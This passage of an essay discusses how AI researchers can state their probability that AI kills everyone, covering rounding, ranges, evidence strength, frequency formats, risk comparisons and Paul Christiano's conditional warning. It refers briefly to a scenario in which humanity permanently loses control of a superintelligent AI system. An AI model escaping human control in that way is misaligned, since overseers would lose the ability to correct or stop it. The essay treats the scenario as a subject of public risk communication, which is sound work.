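Shapira's defence works better for interviews than for headlines, because he can ask his guests what they mean and a newspaper reader can't. But it does show how precise a number stated in public needs to be. Listeners learn a lot from hearing whether a speaker believes the risk is 0.1%, 20% or 90%, and very little from hearing whether she believes it is 20% or 23%. "More than 10%" rules out 0.1% but leaves both 20% and 90% open.

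### Four ways of answering the question

*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026), a post from November, starts with a lab employee who believes there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. Listeners will assume that an expert used an established procedure to reach such a figure. Valentine offers four ways around this problem but admits that he doesn't know any great ones.

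The employee could say that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about background assumptions, but that if forced to give a number, she would say 20%. Valentine thinks this works until somebody quotes it out of context. The warnings come first and the number comes last, in its own sentence, so a journalist can easily quote the "20%" and drop the rest without changing a word.

She could use words, such as "a small but serious chance". Valentine notes that this loses the estimate, and it may also change how likely people think the event is. *Words or numbers?*, a review of experiments on medical side effects, combined ten comparisons and found that people judged a side effect more likely when its frequency was described in words than when it was given as a number. For AI risk, words could easily have the opposite effect, since "small" may suggest much less than 20%. Anyone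 who shortens the phrase also has to choose between "a small chance" and "a serious chance", which will leave readers with very different impressions.

Valentine's third suggestion is to quote a survey. The employee could say that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%. That is true, but if someone has asked what she thinks, they will assume that she roughly agrees. A headline might even put her name next to the 5%. She could also have quoted the survey's mean, 16.2%, which is much more alarming. The survey is useful as background to her own view: "The typical AI researcher said 5% in 2023, but I think it's about 20%."

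Finally, she could decline to give a number and say that the risk is far too high and should be the most important policy priority. Valentine thinks this conveys hardly anything. That seems too harsh, because it tells people that she wants urgent action. But someone who believed 2% could say the same, and so could someone who believed 70%. Nanda once declined because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. This is a good reason for someone who has no settled figure. It is a weaker reason for someone who has one and would share it with colleagues. (Nanda has since given the press a lower bound.)

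Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong but refuse to give a number. Most public statements do need more explanation. But explanations don't replace an estimate, because a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is, as may have happened in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Explaining the situation loses the least, provided the employee moves the event, the date and her best guess to her first sentence. A journalist who stops there will still report her view correctly.

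### Building the statement

The researcher whose best guess is 20%, and who could defend anything from 10% to 50%, can build her statement one sentence at a time.

A best guess should be a round number. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) says he had published a figure of 3.38% just over a year earlier. His estimate had moved by 14 percentage points, about 1,400 times the 0.01-point precision he gave it. Publishing the change was admirable, but a reader who sees "17.42%" may think he can tell it apart from 17.43%. He could have written "about 17%" without losing anything important.

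A researcher who gives a range should explain that it shows where her estimate might end up after another year of study, so that nobody takes it for the spread of opinion among experts. She should also say whether her figure gives weight to colleagues who disagree. If her own view is 20%, and giving weight to theirs would lower it to 15%, she can honestly give either figure as long as she says which it is.

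She also needs to say how much evidence she has, because the probability alone doesn't show it. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four might. You could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one in three, since that is the proportion among the faces you have seen. Somebody who had seen all six faces and counted two stars would also say one in three.

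Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's knowledge into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence either way. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance gets

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 25%.

An expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance gets

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%.

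Both would tell a minister "25%", though the second thinks she knows almost nothing relevant. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. He accepts that the answers will be guesses too. For a general audience, one plain sentence about the strength of the evidence is probably enough.

She should then say what would change her mind. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that a credible forecast shows its assumptions and the observations that would change it. Those observations give the public something to check before 2036. She could also give a forecast for one of the smaller disasters Harford mentions, such as AI causing a billion-pound loss.

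Finally, she says what she wants done and whether that recommendation depends on the exact figure. If she would support the same policy at 5%, her audience can take it seriously without accepting her estimate of 20%.

Here is the whole statement, with the support for each part.

| What she says | What the advice rests on |
|---|---|
| "My best guess is that there's a 20% chance AI kills everyone by the end of 2036." | Health guidance for stating the period. Judgement for putting everything in the first sentence |
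| "After another year of studying this, I could end up anywhere from 10% to 50%." | Experiments with other statistics, in which adding a range to a best guess cost little or no trust. Judgement for explaining what the range means |
| "That's my own view, and many AI researchers would give a lower figure." | Judgement |
| "Nobody can calculate this. I'm going by how AI systems behave in tests, and by the fact that we have no reliable way to control one much cleverer than us." | Judgement, and it may cost some trust: in the sea-level study, the benefit of a range disappeared when scientists added that nobody could quantify the full effects |
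| "I'd go below 10% if someone found a dependable way to check what an AI system is really aiming at." | Judgement |
| "Even if I thought the risk was 5%, I'd want governments to stop companies building superintelligence until someone could show it was safe." | Judgement |

The statement takes less than a minute to say aloud. Nobody seems to have tested it, or anything much like it, on an audience. She should keep the sentence about calculation, even if it makes her slightly less persuasive, because it's true and because listeners would otherwise assume that somebody had done a calculation.

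### Three people who could all say "more than 10%"

Most speakers will have less than a minute to say what they believe. Imagine a reporter asks Anna, Beth and Clare for one sentence each about the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036. Anna puts it at 12% and would be surprised if anything moved her outside 10% to 14%. Beth's best guess is 30%, but she could imagine ending up anywhere from 5% to 55%. Clare puts it at 85% and doesn't expect to fall below 80%. All three could truthfully say "more than 10%". Suppose a listener who hears this infers 12%.

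| Speaker | Error if she says "more than 10%" | A better sentence | If a headline keeps only the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 12% | None | "I think there's a little over a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036." | "10%", two points too low |
| Beth, 30% | 18 points too low | "My best guess is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036, but new evidence could move me anywhere from 5% to 55%." | "30%", correct but without her uncertainty |
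| Clare, 85% | 73 points too low | "I think AI will probably kill everyone by the end of 2036, and I'd put the chance above 80%." | "80%", five points too low |

A lower bound is honest for Anna because listeners infer from it the figure she believes. She could equally well say "about 12%". She should be ready to explain why she is so sure, since few people could claim such a firm estimate of an unprecedented event. Robins's estimate moved seven times as far in a year as Anna thinks hers could move in either direction.

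If Beth said "more than 10%" out of caution, listeners would think that her estimate was much lower than it is and that she had ruled out anything below 10%, when she can easily imagine being persuaded of 5%. She needs the range to show how unsettled her view is, and the best guess to stop people choosing whichever end of the range they like. If she could give only one, she should give the best guess, because a journalist who cuts "between 5% and 55%" down to one number will probably print "as high as 55%" or "as low as 5%", neither of which she believes.

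Clare can also use a lower bound, as long as it is close to what she believes. "Above 80%" leaves listeners a 20-point range in which to guess her estimate, while "more than 10%" leaves them a 90-point range. If the reporter drops the number, the rest of her sentence, "AI will probably kill everyone", still states her view.

People may trust Clare less for being candid. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, showed people in the UK a person's chance of dying from the virus, and those who saw 20% trusted the information slightly less than those who saw 0.01%. The difference was small, and none of the risks tested was close to 80%. But people may well be more suspicious of very alarming figures. That would give Clare a reason to explain her estimate well, but not to state a number she doesn't believe.

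### "One in ten", aircraft and operations

Communicators often replace a percentage with a frequency, such as "1 in 10", because it is easier to picture, but it may also be more frightening. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* describes research in which people perceived more danger when told that ten of every 100 patients would commit violence than when told that a patient had a 10% chance of doing so. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four imaginary cases.

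Freeman and colleagues also found that "1 in X" made risks seem greater than other formats did. But participants rated several risks in a row, and the format made no difference among those who saw the 1% risk first and so had nothing to compare it with. A newspaper reader who sees one figure in a headline is in much the same position, so the experiments give no strong reason to expect "1 in 10" to alarm readers more than "10%". For COVID risks, Freeman and colleagues recommend relying mainly on percentages and adding a frequency for balance.

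The risk of human extinction from AI is also hard to express as a frequency, because a frequency needs a group to count. "Ten in every 100 patients" makes sense, but there is only one human species. A listener who hears "a one-in-ten chance that AI kills people" could also think it means that AI will kill a tenth of the population. This is a guess, but "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" is at least harder to misunderstand.

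Speakers can also explain a probability by comparing it to coin tosses. A 12% chance is about as likely as three heads in a row, and 25% is as likely as two. Listeners don't need to know any statistics to understand these comparisons. Their disadvantage is that coin tosses are pure luck, while AI risk depends on facts nobody knows yet and on decisions people can still change.

Comparisons with familiar dangers stir more emotion, but they also bring in assumptions that may not fit AI. The comparison with a Boeing aircraft understates the danger of AI in some ways, because passengers can stay at home, a crash kills hundreds of people instead of billions, and investigators can use the wreckage to make the next aircraft safer. It can also be unfair to AI. Airlines could offer the same journey on a safer aircraft, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases may see no other way to get those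 cures as soon. The odds of a crash also come from counting flights, so the comparison can make a degree of belief about AI sound like a measurement.

A dangerous operation is a better comparison for people who expect great benefits from AI. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly consent to surgery that has a 10% chance of killing her if it is her only hope. But humanity as a whole isn't dying, and most people haven't consented to the risk from AI.

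Experiments disagree about whether comparisons help. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* found that comparing the cancer risk from radiation with the risk from smoking improved both people's perceived and actual understanding of the risk. It didn't make them distrust the information, although published guidelines had suggested that it would. For COVID, Freeman and colleagues concluded that telling people the odds of other dangers was less helpful than describing the sorts of people at higher and lower risk from the virus.

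One possible explanation is that the Fukushima researchers compared two causes of the same disease. The closest equivalent for AI would be to compare the probability of extinction from AI with that of extinction from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Those probabilities are also judgements, so the comparison wouldn't make the AI figure look better tested than it is. It would be less vivid than a comparison with an aircraft, and nobody seems to have tested it.

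A speaker could also compare the figure with the levels of risk that people usually tolerate. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* reports some evidence that people aren't seriously concerned about an annual risk of one in a million, while most find an annual risk of death of one in a thousand or one in a hundred unacceptable. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year,

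or about 1 in 95. That would be unacceptable to most people even if only their own lives were at stake. The even spread is a simplification, since anyone who fears superintelligence will expect most of the danger to come in the years when companies are able to build it. People also tolerate less risk when a danger is unfamiliar, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and extinction by AI is all three.

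### Warning people with a condition instead of a number

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in the same week as Hubinger's post. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently. He wrote that in that case most people could then die.

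This warning has advantages over a bare percentage. It gives the cause of the danger and suggests a remedy, which is not to build superintelligence until alignment has improved. People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can still agree with the warning. It also roughly meets Yudkowsky's demand for a probability that depends on what people do, since "I expect" implies more than 50%.

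It doesn't indicate how likely the condition is. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could accept every word and not be worried. A careless journalist could also remove the "if" and report that Christiano expects humanity to lose control.

In a footnote, Christiano put the risk, all things considered, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He explained that these were subjective beliefs meant to show roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. This is a good way to qualify a figure. Some commenters still thought his position as a director had made the statement milder.

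Axios quoted the conditional warning and left out the percentages. Its readers learned why Christiano was worried, but not how likely he thought disaster was or how soon it might happen. But Axios kept the "if" and did not misrepresent him.

A headline with only the first percentage would have been worse. "OpenAI director puts risk at 4%" sounds reassuring beside Hubinger's "more than 10%", but Christiano's figure covers one year and Hubinger's covers ten. A risk of 4% a year, repeated for ten years, comes to 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. (The outcomes differ as well, since Christiano's figures are for a catastrophic loss of control and Hubinger's is for the death of all humans.)

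Someone with Christiano's beliefs could put the number and the reason in the same sentence: "I think there's about a 15% chance that we permanently lose control of AI by September 2029, because companies may build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it." If a journalist quotes only the part before the comma, readers will miss the reason but still get the estimate, the event and the date.
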